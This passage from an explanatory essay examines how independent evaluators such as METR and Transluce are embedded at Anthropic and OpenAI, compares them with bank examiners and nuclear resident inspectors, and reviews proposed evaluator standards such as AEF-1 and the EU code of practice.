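Gyges also accuses Amodei of bad faith in comparing METR to a bank regulator. The argument does not depend on this accusation, because a completely sincere chief executive could create the same arrangement and a less sincere successor could end it.

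Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that access is limited and says its own is not comparable to an employee's.

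Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices and is glad the programme exists, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention the pledge. The programme may fulfil those commitments, but that would not change what Altman promised.

### How the companies and evaluators reply

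OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce is due to complete a second, broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. Whether it includes results on internal models will be a good test of how serious OpenAI is about these evaluations.

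Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, because criminals could use it or because it has commercial value. Giving evaluators access to it is meant to narrow the gap between what the company and outsiders know. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges has a point here, because a team that relies on a company for equipment, tokens and building access depends on it operationally, even if it receives no money.

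METR's best evidence of its independence is its record of criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and said it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few participants and questions that were too coarse. Three months later Anthropic let METR's team in for the acceleration study, which led to further criticism. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the publications, so it could not have blocked the criticism.

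This is better evidence than a conflict-of-interest statement, but no second team has repeated METR's study, so nobody knows what a team with no prior relationship with the company would have written from the same data. The Gujarat researchers could answer that question because they sent people back to repeat the measurements. No published finding has yet forced Anthropic to choose between keeping its evaluators and shipping an important product. Evaluators who got on well with a company over a risk report might have a very different relationship with it when a launch is at stake.

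### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

In his pledge, Amodei cited banking as a precedent because government examiners work inside some large banks. American nuclear plants also have resident inspectors. Both comparisons are useful mainly because they show how much the AI agreements leave out.

| | Examiners in large US national banks | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Evaluators in AI companies |
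|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Federal law | A contract with the company |
| Access | The bank's books and records | Equivalent to that of plant employees, at any time | What the company agrees to |
| Funding | Compulsory fees on banks | Mostly compulsory fees on the industry | Mainly donors for METR and Transluce, with free computing from companies |
| Rotation | Lead examiners usually change after about five years | At most seven years at one plant | Six weeks to four months for two of OpenAI's pilots |
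| Power behind them | The agency can order a bank to stop a practice | The agency can order a plant to shut down | Publication |

The nuclear rule is the closest to what Amodei and Altman promised, since it compares an inspector's access with an employee's. It also forbids plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. When an evaluator must book interviews from an approved list, the company has more chance to prepare.

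As the funding column shows, banks and nuclear operators pay for much of their own supervision. This does not in itself make their inspectors dependent, because a bank, for example, cannot reduce its fee, choose another examiner or end the inspection if it dislikes the findings. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's goodwill in a way that an examiner does not need a bank's.

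Gyges overstates the contrast in one respect: bank regulators can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot send people to prison themselves. They can also remove managers and impose penalties, which is far more than an evaluator can do.

Bank supervisors have legal authority that METR lacks, but they have still deferred to banks and hesitated to act. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned an internal review, led by the finance professor David Beim, of why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. It found that they had been too deferential to the banks. Supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, and 31 of their warnings were still open when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

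The nuclear industry had a similar case in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors. The regulator had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until the following February. The regulator's own inspector general found that a desire to save the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

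These failures suggest that copying bank or nuclear supervision would not be enough to keep evaluators independent. They also make the AI agreements look more fragile. Inspectors with secure jobs, legal powers and mandatory rotation can still become too sympathetic to the company they inspect, and evaluators who need an invitation to return face at least as much pressure.

Embedded evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners. They can publish their findings, while examiners' findings are generally confidential by law. METR reported that Anthropic's public wording had been less informative than its private estimate. A bank's customers would probably never hear of such a discrepancy. A good system would combine a regulator's right to enter and act with an evaluator's freedom to publish.

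### Proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for third-party evaluators, has tried to set minimum conditions for their work with its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Among other things, the standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with the standard, and will use the standard to document its working conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare the conditions behind different assessments, such as whether evaluators had free access to staff. The conflict-of-interest requirement makes an evaluator's dependence visible, but the evaluator still has to find other funders to reduce it.

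*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Such a scale would discourage companies from using the same word for very different arrangements. METR had unusually deep access, but its study lasted 11 weeks and relied on data from Anthropic, so it seems to belong towards the lower end. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld or altered data, but 15 interviews are not enough to rule it out.

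The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal definition of independence. Under the code, external evaluators should have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer, and should reach their conclusions free of its control. They also need suitable expertise and security. METR and Transluce do well on control over their conclusions but less well on operational independence, for the reasons above. Goodfire would find it harder to qualify if it mainly advises OpenAI's researchers.

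The code has exceptions that a reluctant company could use. A company does not need external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators in the field. This shortage, which Gyges treats as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement, can therefore become a lawful reason not to use external evaluators.

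None of these standards lets the public see redacted evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. A permanent version would give a government body the right to read every unredacted assessment and question the evaluators in private. This would protect trade secrets from rivals while letting someone outside the company judge whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion. Officials would need the power to act on what they read. They would also need enough technical knowledge to understand it, which the FAA lacked with the 737 MAX.
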